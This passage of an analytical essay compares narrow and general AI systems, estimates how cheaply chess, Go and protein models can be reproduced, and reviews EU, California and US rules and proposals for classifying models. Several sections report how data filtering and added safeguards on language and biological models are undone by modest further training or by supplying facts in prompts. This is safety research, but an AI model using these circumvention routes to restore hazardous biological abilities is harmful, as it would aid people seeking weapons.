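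This distinction explains why AlphaGo Zero persuaded one side and not the other. Yudkowsky was mainly arguing that simple learning algorithms are powerful. AlphaGo Zero was real evidence for this, though it learned only one game and had a few features that suited Go. AlphaZero strengthened the evidence two months later by adding chess and shogi. Hanson's doubts were about systems with abilities as broad as the world economy, and a method that produces a separate specialist for each task, each prepared by people, does not show how to build such a system.

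### How the forecasts turned out

Another participant in the discussion suggested that if AI systems became steadily more capable over many years without becoming more complicated, that would favour Yudkowsky. Language models largely met this condition. GPT-3 had nearly the same design as GPT-2 but was much larger and could do far more. Hanson had expected broad ability to require complicated combinations of tools, and on this point his forecast did poorly.

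His view of human knowledge held up better. AlphaGo Zero improved when DeepMind removed the human games, but language models, whose learning algorithm was simple, owe much of their breadth to enormous amounts of complex human writing. AlphaGo Zero was a misleading precedent because the rules of Go contain everything a player needs to know, and no comparable set of rules exists for medicine or law.

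There has also been no foom so far. Broad ability arrived over several years and at several companies, and no single system has overtaken the rest of the world. Longterm Wiki quotes an analysis that puts Hanson slightly ahead of Yudkowsky on specific predictions from their debate, but Yudkowsky has written that he came out of it better.

Drexler reviewed his own forecasts after the release of GPT-4 in 2023. He had expected separate systems for separate services, and he acknowledged that one language model could translate, summarise documents, answer medical questions and write code. In 2019 he had argued that giving one system such varied abilities would be more complicated than building a collection of specialised services. He wrote that the success of language models weakened that argument significantly but not decisively. He still thought his overall picture fitted well, partly because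 developers were adapting general models to particular jobs through fine-tuning and instructions. His concession is more persuasive than his favourable verdict because he was judging his own forecasts.

Protein design is a useful test because Goldfeder and colleagues chose proteins as their main example of the value of specialists. They predicted that an AI for folding both proteins and laundry would not match a specialist at either job. OpenAI's early work on proteins followed the specialist approach. *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* describes GPT-4b micro, which OpenAI trained on protein sequences with added information about their evolution and function. By June 2026, a general-purpose model could do some of this work. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model excelled at carrying out protein-design procedures and reproducing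 published AI tools for biology.

This finding is evidence against the idea that only a specialist can do useful work on proteins. It is much weaker evidence that specialists are unnecessary, because protein-design procedures may use specialised models. If they do, the finding fits Drexler's picture of general and narrow services working together. Goldfeder and colleagues also recommend combining specialists, and they allow that a general system might match a specialist if it developed specialised parts internally. This exception makes their prediction hard to refute, since almost any successful network might have such parts. A clearer test would compare a general model alone, specialised models alone and both together on the same protein targets, with the same amount of compute.

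## How much safety comes from narrow training material

A developer who says that a system is safe because it is narrow may mean that this particular trained model cannot do some harmful task, or that nobody can cheaply make a version that does it. If the task were playing Go, the first claim would be true of AlphaZero's chess network, which cannot play it. The second would be false, because DeepMind trained a Go network with the same algorithm, and other people have since trained strong Go networks for far less money.

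In the notation of the first section, the copy claim is that X lies outside scope(θ). The cost claim is about the cheapest other model θ′ whose scope includes X. If X is within the scope of the learning algorithm, some training material D′ would produce such a model, and the cost claim then depends on how much it costs to obtain D′ and train on it.

### Testing a model that does not change

Drexler's distinction between learning and competence supports the copy claim. Because an AI system can perform without learning, each released version can be "a fixed, stable software object". Drexler expects developers to build upgraded versions centrally and test them before release.

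Suppose a tester gives a frozen model n random inputs of the kind it will receive in use, and the model never does X. If the model did X on a fraction p of such inputs, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)ⁿ, which is below 5% whenever p is greater than about 3/n. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the tester can be fairly confident the model does X on fewer than 0.03% of such inputs. If a model keeps learning during use, the result applies only to the version that was tested.

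This calculation assumes that users choose inputs the way the tester does. Someone who wants the model to do X will instead look for the rare inputs that work. KataGo's record against strong Go players did not reveal its vulnerability to the ring attack, which Wang and colleagues found by looking for weaknesses.

A trained model may be able to do a task even if its parameters lack the necessary knowledge. A user might put that knowledge in the prompt, or the model might find it with a search engine or train a specialist model to do the task. Anyone with access to the weights can also train the model further. If the weights are public, a test of the original is weak evidence about the modified versions that people may run later.

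AlphaZero's chess network avoids most of these problems because it can output only chess moves. No input can make it write an email, so nobody has to test for that. A language model can output any text, so whether it can explain a particular topic depends entirely on what it has learned. Tests can provide evidence that it cannot explain the topic, but never proof.

### What a new version would need

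A person who already has the learning algorithm still needs four things to train a model for X: data or a simulator, an objective, computing power, and enough skill to make the training work. Roughly,

cost of X = data + objective + compute + skill

for the cheapest combination that works. Anything the person already has costs nothing, and a single expensive item can outweigh all the others. The protection is therefore roughly the cost of the scarcest item that the person lacks.

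*Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, estimates that training AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, cost around $1 million at 2021 prices and could now cost as little as $50,000. The training data came from the Protein Data Bank, a public collection that took decades of laboratory work and about $12 billion to build. Because the collection is public, somebody with some skill can train the algorithm for $50,000. If it were secret and they had to repeat the laboratory work, the same algorithm would cost them about $12 billion, or 240,000 times as much, and cheaper chips would hardly reduce the total.

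The objective is often the easiest item to change. *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) reports that a system for designing safe drugs proposed toxic molecules once researchers rewarded toxicity instead of penalising it. Similarly, swapping AlphaZero's scores for winning and losing would be a tiny change to the program, and the same loop would then train a network to get itself checkmated. Removing dangerous examples from D may therefore not be enough, since the remaining examples can become dangerous under another objective.

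Lack of skill is also becoming less of a barrier to building biological models. Righetti and colleagues report that three graduate students took four months to build Boltz-1, an open model that matches AlphaFold 3's accuracy. They expect coding agents to lower the barrier further, because building a biological model is largely the kind of engineering these agents already do.

### How AlphaZero became cheap to reproduce

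Compute was the scarce resource for training AlphaZero, because few organisations had 5,000 TPUs available. DeepMind had published the method, the rules of Go are enough to generate unlimited practice games, and the objective is simply to win.

Facebook reproduced the Go results with ELF OpenGo, which was trained on 2,000 graphics processors (GPUs) for about two weeks. KataGo, described in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019), then surpassed ELF OpenGo after training on about 27 GPUs for 19 days, roughly a fiftieth of the computation. Other open projects spread the work over many people's computers, including Leela Zero for Go, which ran for several years, and Leela Chess Zero for chess.

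Wu saved some computation through general changes to the training loop. AlphaZero searches equally hard before every move, although each game provides only one final result for learning the value of positions. KataGo does a full search on only a quarter of its moves and a quick search on the rest, so it finishes more games with the same hardware. Other savings depended on knowledge of Go. KataGo's network also predicts which player will own each point on the board at the end of the game, so the feedback shows which region it misjudged as well as who won.

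Knowledge of Go reduces the compute needed to train only Go programs, whereas an improvement to the general loop could reduce it for every task within the algorithm's scope, including tasks its inventor never considered. Wu attributes much of the speed-up to improvements that don't depend on Go.

Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, used even less hardware, training a network from random weights in two and a half days on one machine with eight GPUs. The network learned from 3.25 million games, compared with 44 million for AlphaZero. The run used 480 GPU-hours, which would cost about $1,900 at $4 an hour.

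| Training run | Game | Processors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Go | 5,000 TPUs | 41 TPU-years |
| ELF OpenGo | Go | 2,000 GPUs | 74 GPU-years |
| KataGo, first main run | Go | about 27 GPUs | 1.4 GPU-years |
| AlphaZero | chess | 5,000 TPUs | 5 TPU-years |
| Braun | chess | 8 GPUs | 0.05 GPU-years |

The processors differ, so the totals are only a rough guide. Wu gives 41 TPU-years for AlphaZero's Go run, while the 13-day run in the *Science* paper comes to about 178 TPU-years.

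The chess programs also differ in strength. Braun's network, searching 100,000 times per move, scored 53% against a version of Stockfish limited to 200,000 positions per move, which gives it a rating of 3,251 on the project's own scale. The Stockfish that lost to AlphaZero was an older version, but it examined about 60 million positions per second. The result shows that a very strong chess player is now cheap to train, but not that it would match AlphaZero. The bill also doesn't reflect the skill involved, since Braun tried several plausible improvements that did not help.

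Most people who want a superhuman Go player no longer need to train one, because Wu put KataGo's code and trained networks online. Its later networks took more than 15,000 GPU-days to train, about 29 times as many as the first, but anyone can download them. Publishing a trained model lets other people get its abilities at almost no cost, however expensive the training was.

### Language models trained on filtered text

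Developers can try to keep a language model ignorant of a subject by removing text about it from the training material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with biology that might help someone make a weapon. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text, and tested them with questions about related but fairly harmless facts.

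One model was trained on all the text. For the others, a program removed the documents, about 8% of the total, that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious keywords. In one version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents from the last stage of training and kept those it judged harmless. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on other subjects. On the biology questions, they did no better than chance when they had to rate each answer without seeing the others. Their knowledge was harder to judge from ordinary multiple-choice questions, because a model can sometimes guess well without knowing the subject. Always choosing the longest answer, for example, gets 46% of the original test right.

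The researchers then tried to undo the filtering by training the models further on the kind of text they had removed. Safeguards that developers add to a finished model usually fail within a few hundred steps of such training. The filtered models resisted it for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text restored none of the missing knowledge, although it quickly undid a safeguard added to a finished model.

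Ten thousand steps is a large improvement but still a small obstacle. The 300 million tokens involved are less than 0.06% of the text the models had already learned from, and *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of such a run at about $50. Nearly all the computation went into the filtered model's grammar, general knowledge and ability to reason. Anyone who downloads the model gets these for free and pays only to train it on the missing subject.

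O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands, but they think suitable text would be harder to get than compute. The documents and questions they used cost more than $200,000 to create, and really dangerous material would probably take more expertise to assemble. On these figures, someone starting from nothing would spend thousands of times as much on data as on compute, but this estimate holds only if nobody has published a suitable collection.

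Further training is not always necessary to get around filtering. O'Brien and colleagues also wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant summary. Filtering had removed facts from the parameters, but the models could still use the same facts when they appeared in the prompt. A second safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous text, prevented this. No combination of safeguards withstood further training together with a prompt that supplied the relevant facts.

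The researchers note that a person who can find the right passage gains little from a model that repeats it. This is reassuring for models of this size, which mostly had to pick out a stated fact. It is less reassuring for a much stronger model, which might combine several passages and reach conclusions its user would have missed.

Filtering seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. Earlier experiments that removed toxic text sometimes produced models that were easier to provoke into generating it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because precise scientific facts come from a few documents, whereas a model needs no special knowledge to be rude. Restricting the training data may therefore keep a model from learning how to do something without making it less likely to try.

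### Finer filters and active suppression

A document about farming or war may contain two sentences of medicine, and removing the whole document wastes the rest. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford removed individual words and phrases instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

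The largest model trained with word-level filtering predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. When whole documents were removed instead, the figure was about 1/30. The model trained with word-level filtering scored close to chance on two medical exams. It lost a little ability in biology but none in other sciences.

The factor of 7,000 measures how little medicine the model learned from filtered text, not how much more computation someone would need to teach it medicine, since they would use medical text. When Rathi and Radford trained on medical text, the model built with their best filter needed 13 times as many tokens as a model whose knowledge had been removed after training. That is a useful gain, but the removal method gives little protection.

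Filters also make mistakes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes one filter that caught 98% of the unwanted material, but more than half of what it removed was harmless. The 2% that gets through can matter, because models learn even from small amounts of text. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, picked up some basic French from occasional phrases in English documents. One alternative is to steer unwanted knowledge into a specific group of parameters during training and delete those parameters afterwards, which can work even when many harmful examples are unlabeled.

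Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with active suppression. After every 50 steps of ordinary training, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the medical documents they had removed. They measured how many tokens of medical text a model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. Models with about a billion parameters needed 100,000 tokens after filtering alone and 2.09 million after filtering and suppression. Suppression also made the models somewhat worse at biology, though much less than at medicine.

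That is a 20-fold increase, but from a very small number. Training a model of this size on 2.09 million tokens takes less than a minute on one H100, a high-end GPU, by the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. This estimate leaves out the trial runs needed to find good settings. The trend with model size is more encouraging than the figure, because suppression only tripled the number of tokens for the smallest model, which had 113 million parameters. Nobody knows yet whether the advantage keeps growing in models hundreds of times larger.

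These token counts are far smaller than the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two experiments measured different things. A small model trained on general web text knows little medicine even without a filter, so a filtered model can easily catch up with it. Answering specialist questions, as in *Deep Ignorance*, is harder.

### Biological models trained without viruses

Some AI models learn from protein or gene sequences instead of text. Developers of several open models have left the sequences of certain viruses out of the training data to make the models less useful to someone trying to make a dangerous virus. Whether this works depends partly on how much a model can infer about the missing viruses from the rest of the data.

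Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. The filtered models were worse at predicting viral proteins and almost unchanged on others, and the difference grew with model size. Making the models bigger did not make up for the missing data. Larger unfiltered models were much better at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but the filtered models improved only 36% as much with size, compared with 99% as much on other proteins.

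Further training on the missing proteins let the largest model catch up with its unfiltered version in at most 20 hours on one H100, or about $80. Smaller models needed less, so the cost might become a real obstacle for much larger ones, but it is far from that now. The estimate leaves out the cost of collecting the sequences, most of which are already public. The experiment measured how well the models predict proteins, and nobody has a reliable way to convert that into a level of danger.

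| Model | Left out of training | Further training needed to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, 6.9 billion parameters | hazardous biology | up to about 300 million tokens, or about $50 |
| Glarou and Jaggi, 1 billion parameters, filtering only | medicine | 100,000 tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi, 1 billion parameters, with suppression | medicine | 2.09 million tokens |
| Maiwald and colleagues, 3 billion parameters | viral proteins | $47 to $79 |

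The breadth of the exclusion also matters. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some families of viruses, the models got worse mainly at those families, so training on distant relatives had not made up for the missing data. But *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) found that leaving out a single species gives little protection if a model can train on closely related ones. A developer who removes only a short list of named species may therefore remove much less competence than the list suggests.

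Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, studied Evo 2, a genome model whose developers had excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells from its training data. Further training restored part of the missing ability, but the model remained well below a specialised tool on the one practical task they tested. In this case the exclusion was easy to partly undo, but doing so added little to what other software already offered. Righetti and colleagues later reported that an AI engineer with no background in biology had largely repeated this work in a weekend using a coding agent.

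### Three narrow systems compared

A hand-written chess engine, AlphaZero's chess network and a language model trained on filtered text each lack some abilities, but they would acquire them in different ways.

| | Hand-written chess engine | AlphaZero's chess network | Language model trained on filtered text |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Missing competence** | playing Go | playing Go | knowledge of the removed subject |
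| **What must change** | the rules and the code that evaluates positions | the rules, the input and output formats, and the parameters | the parameters, or only the prompt |
| **What carries over** | some of the search code | the training program, but little or nothing in the network | language, reasoning and all other knowledge |
| **Main cost** | expert programming | compute: 1.4 GPU-years for KataGo's first run | suitable text; compute can be under $100 |
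| **Can the frozen copy gain it from its input?** | no | no | partly |

The copy claim is strongest for the two chess programs, because neither can represent a move in Go, and weakest for the language model, which can learn from a prompt.

Systems are harder to rank on the cost claim. Turning a hand-written chess engine into a strong Go player would be extremely difficult, and no hand-written Go program had reached professional strength before learned networks arrived. But anyone who wants a Go player can download KataGo instead. The cost of X depends on the cheapest route available anywhere, so developers cannot establish the cost claim by studying only their own system. The claim can also become false if someone else publishes a better algorithm, a dataset or a trained model, even when the developers' system has not changed.

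Someone who wants the knowledge missing from the filtered language model can also get it elsewhere, such as from a model trained on unfiltered text. Filtering still helps if the filtered model is more capable than the unfiltered alternatives, but it helps less as they catch up.

### Data that are hard to obtain

Cheap compute, public algorithms and coding agents weaken the claim about cost, but they don't supply measurements that nobody has published. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and Hanke, 2026) argues on this basis that controlling data may be one of the most effective ways to limit dangerous biological models. It proposes five levels of protection for pathogen data, based on how much each type would add to a model's dangerous abilities, with rules for newly created data. More than 100 researchers endorsed data controls at a conference marking 50 years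 since the Asilomar meeting on the safety of genetic engineering.

Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that supporters of this plan want to restrict only a narrow band of data and leave most biology open. The finding that protein models did not infer missing families from the others supports their plan. If models could easily fill such gaps, restricting a small part of the data would achieve little.

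Barriers based on data and compute also weaken differently over time. Computing power gets cheaper gradually, so a developer can estimate how long a compute barrier will last. A barrier based on restricted data may remain fully effective for decades, because repeating the laboratory work stays expensive, but it fails all at once if somebody posts the data online. Axios likewise points out that nobody can recall high-risk data from the open web.

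Whether a restriction on training data lasts depends on where the data come from. Restricting AlphaZero's data could not have worked, because the rules of chess fit on a page and a computer can generate millions of games from them. The same is largely true of mathematics and programming, where software can check each attempt. Experimental biology is different because every new measurement takes materials, time and a laboratory. Text falls in between, because people can write it again from other sources, and so can a language model already trained on the subject.

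Righetti and colleagues favour data controls but are unsure how much they would achieve. Some dangerous abilities may need little or no new data. Coding agents might also compile useful datasets from information scattered across the appendices of published papers. Companies and governments are paying for large new biological datasets because they are valuable to medicine. For these reasons, Righetti and colleagues also recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA and checking the identity of people who use the most powerful biological models.

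A developer can add another barrier by running a model on its own servers and not offering further training, so that outsiders cannot retrain it, however much data they have. Even the filtered models' ability to use information in a prompt can then be useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could keep sensitive knowledge in a separate database and let the model consult it only when working for trusted users. A vaccine researcher and a stranger would then get different answers from the same weights. The protection would depend on who can open the database and how well the company guards the weights.

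## Whether laws classify the method, the data or the model

Restricting a model's training data to make it safer may also bring lighter regulation, depending on what the law classifies. The European Union looks mainly at what a trained model can do. California also looks at the training data, and a US order that is no longer in force had a special rule for biological data. None of these rules covers a learning algorithm by itself, although a proposed treaty would restrict research on some algorithms.

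### The European Union's test

The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into a variety of products by other companies. These criteria concern the model's scope. The definition mentions training on large amounts of data with *self-supervision*, in which a model learns to predict parts of its data from other parts, but only as an example, so a model trained another way could also qualify.

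The Act does not explain how to measure generality, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rough test that is not legally binding. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication) and it can generate language, as text or speech, or produce images or video from text. That amount of computation is typical for training a model with about a billion parameters. At six operations per parameter per token, for example, training a model with 1.54 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens takes about 1.7 × 10²³ operations. The test includes language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

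The Commission accepts that computing power is an imperfect measure of generality, so it allows exceptions in both directions. Its examples include several specialised models:

| Model | Training operations | Listed type of output? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model trained on varied text | 10²⁴ | yes | probably |
| Small language model with few abilities | 10²² | yes | no |
| Speech transcription | 10²⁴ | yes | no, if it does little else |
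| Music from written prompts and lyrics | 10²⁴ | yes | no, if it does little else |
| Chess or video games | 10²⁴ | no | no |
| Weather | 10²⁴ | no | no |

The transcription and music models pass both parts of the rough test but still fall outside the definition, because a model's abilities take precedence over the numbers. An earlier draft gave more weight to the data. According to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, it set the threshold at 10²² operations and let developers rebut the presumption by citing characteristics of their training data. In the final version, broad data are still evidence of generality, but the exemption depends on the model's abilities.

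A chess network on AlphaZero's scale would be far below the threshold of 10²³ operations anyway. It applies about 22 million weights on each of 64 squares, so it needs about 2.8 billion operations to evaluate a position and about 8.4 billion to learn from one. Training on 700,000 batches of 4,096 positions comes to about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, a four-thousandth of the threshold. The practice games took around 400 times as much, or 10²² operations, if they averaged 100 moves. But for this threshold the Commission counts only computation that contributes directly to parameter updates, which seems to exclude the practice games.

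The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses *systemic risk*, meaning large-scale risk from the most advanced models. Its developer must test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission also counts the computation used to generate private training data toward the threshold. A developer can contest the presumption with evidence that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, including how the developer selected the training data. The Commission does not accept safeguards as grounds for an exemption. Filtering one dangerous subject out of the data would probably not earn an exemption either, since the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did as well as the unfiltered one on other subjects.

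### Further training in EU law

The Commission regards everything after the start of the main training run, including further training by the same company, as part of one model's life. A model that its developer retrained every few hours would legally remain one model. If it posed systemic risk, the developer would have to keep assessing it throughout its life, which suits a changing model better than a single test before release.

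A company that modifies another company's general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into the original model. That threshold is very high for sensitive knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues used at most 0.06% of the original amount of text to restore knowledge that filtering had removed, and the computation for a given model grows in proportion to the text. A modification can therefore make a model much more dangerous while using hundreds of times less computation than the threshold. The Commission currently expects few modifications to reach the threshold and may revise its approach.

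The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. The definition of a general-purpose model is not among the eight main changes described in Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The compute thresholds may still change, since LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of them among the Commission's plans for the year.

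The Omnibus also postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others. Those rules depend mostly on what people use a system for, such as hiring, so a narrow model can fall under them.

### California's test

California's SB 53, which the state enacted in September 2025, begins with a definition of a foundation model. In the text published in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a model has to meet three conditions:

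- It was "trained on a broad data set", which is a condition on the training material.
- It was "designed for generality of output", which depends on what the developer intended.
- It is "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks", which depends on the model and on what further work could make of it.

The two definitions could give different results for a model that learned unexpectedly broad skills from narrow training data. It could count as a general-purpose model in the EU, where the definition depends on the model's abilities. It would not meet California's definition, which requires broad training data, whatever its abilities.

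SB 53 regulates only foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which it calls frontier models. The total includes any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that the developer adds later. Developers of these models must publish a report on each new model and notify the state of critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model giving expert-level help with biological weapons.

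The law excludes risks from information that is already public in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. This is similar to judging a model by what it adds to the alternatives, except that other foundation models do not count as alternatives.

A small model trained only on virus data is outside SB 53, however dangerous it may be. The legislature acknowledged that models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further laws. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, amendments removed foundation models below the compute threshold from the bill. The amendments also removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the bill covers, and instead required yearly recommendations to the legislature. The law took effect in January 2026, and the first recommendations are due by 1 January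 2027. They have to address the definitions of frontier models and their developers, but they don't have to address the definition of a foundation model.

### A lower US threshold for biological data

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required developers to tell the US government about the training and testing of certain powerful models. Until officials set other criteria, it applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the model was trained primarily on biological sequences, such as genes and proteins. SB 53 also uses the 10²⁶ threshold (DLA Piper, 2025).

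The order therefore covered models trained on narrow material at a thousandth of the computation required for other models. This made sense because biological models are usually much smaller than the largest language models, and a single threshold would have missed them all. But the lower threshold applied only to models trained "primarily" on biological data, so a language model trained on a little dangerous biology and a great deal of ordinary text still had the higher one. Further training was another problem because it can take little computation. Twenty hours on one H100 processor was enough to train Maiwald and colleagues' largest protein model on the missing viruses. That is at most about 7 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than a thousandth of the lower threshold.

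President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, so neither threshold has any legal force now.

### Limits on combined abilities

*Keep the Future Human*, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, proposes rules that become stricter as a system combines more of three properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system strong in only one would face light rules, depending on its risks and uses, while one strong in all three would need approval before training and very strong evidence of safety before release. Aguirre would also cap the computation for any model at 10²⁷ operations in training and 10²⁰ per second in use.

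He reasons that a system with all three properties could replace people in most work and escape their control, while narrower or less independent tools could provide many of the same benefits.

The main difficulty is deciding which systems are general, as Aguirre's own examples show. The table in Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* lists chess programs and DeepMind's AlphaFold as narrow, but MuZero as general-purpose AI. It defines general-purpose AI as adaptable to various tasks, including some it was not trained for. That definition fits MuZero's learning algorithm but not its single-game networks. A regulator following the table literally would have to treat a MuZero chess network as general and an AlphaZero chess network as narrow, although they do the same job. A rule based on capability also requires an agreed list of tasks to test.

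### Limits on research into methods

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty in 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and put those between 10²² and 10²⁴ under supervision. It would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify, including work on more efficient training methods and on ways to train large models with scattered or ordinary hardware.

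MIRI wants to restrict research because better algorithms weaken a limit on compute. If researchers reduced the compute needed for language models fiftyfold, as KataGo did for Go, a model that now takes 5 × 10²⁵ operations would be within the treaty's limit of 10²⁴. Inspectors could then fail to prevent that model even if they counted every chip correctly.

The strongest objection to banning dangerous research is that nobody can draw a clear line around it. A strict ban might have stopped Wu's work on KataGo, much of which was not specific to Go, and a lenient one might let through a method just as useful for language models. Research on algorithms is also harder to detect than a large training run, because a few people can do much of it with modest equipment. Once they publish a method, inspectors cannot take it back. The treaty would require the United States and China to accept intrusive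 checks on their researchers, and MIRI acknowledges that the political will does not yet exist.

### One developer, three steps

Suppose a company publishes the code for a general game-learning algorithm and uses it to train a chess network at AlphaZero's scale. Later, the company changes the input and output formats, turns protein design into a game with a score, and trains a new model on proteins from dangerous viruses, using 2 × 10²³ operations. The new model produces only protein sequences.

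| Rule or proposal | What it classifies | Publishing the algorithm | Training the chess network | Training the protein model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | model, with compute as a guide | no | no | no |
| California's SB 53 | data, design, model and compute | no | no | no |
| US order of 2023 (revoked) | compute and type of data | no | no | would have applied |
| Aguirre's proposal | model and compute | no | light rules at most | light rules, depending on risk |
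| MIRI's draft treaty | method and compute | possibly banned | possibly supervised | supervised |

The protein model is the most dangerous of the three products, but neither the EU's rules for general-purpose models nor California's SB 53 would apply to it. It is too narrow for the EU rules and has the wrong kind of output. It falls outside SB 53 because its training data are not broad and its training used only a five-hundredth of the law's computation threshold. The revoked US order would have covered it because of its data.

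Only the draft treaty could apply when the company publishes the algorithm. That would depend on whether the method also helps to train more general AI, which may not be clear until somebody tries. The chess network is a borderline case under the treaty's limits on training, because its training takes around 10²² operations when the practice games are included.

The company could instead download a large language model and train it further on text about the same viruses. Under the Commission's rough test, it would take on no duties unless it used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. It would not become a frontier developer in California either, because SB 53 counts the computing power that the company itself has used or intends to use.

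If the company had trained its own language model on broad data using more than 10²⁶ operations and offered it in Europe, both laws would have covered the model even before the company added any text about viruses.
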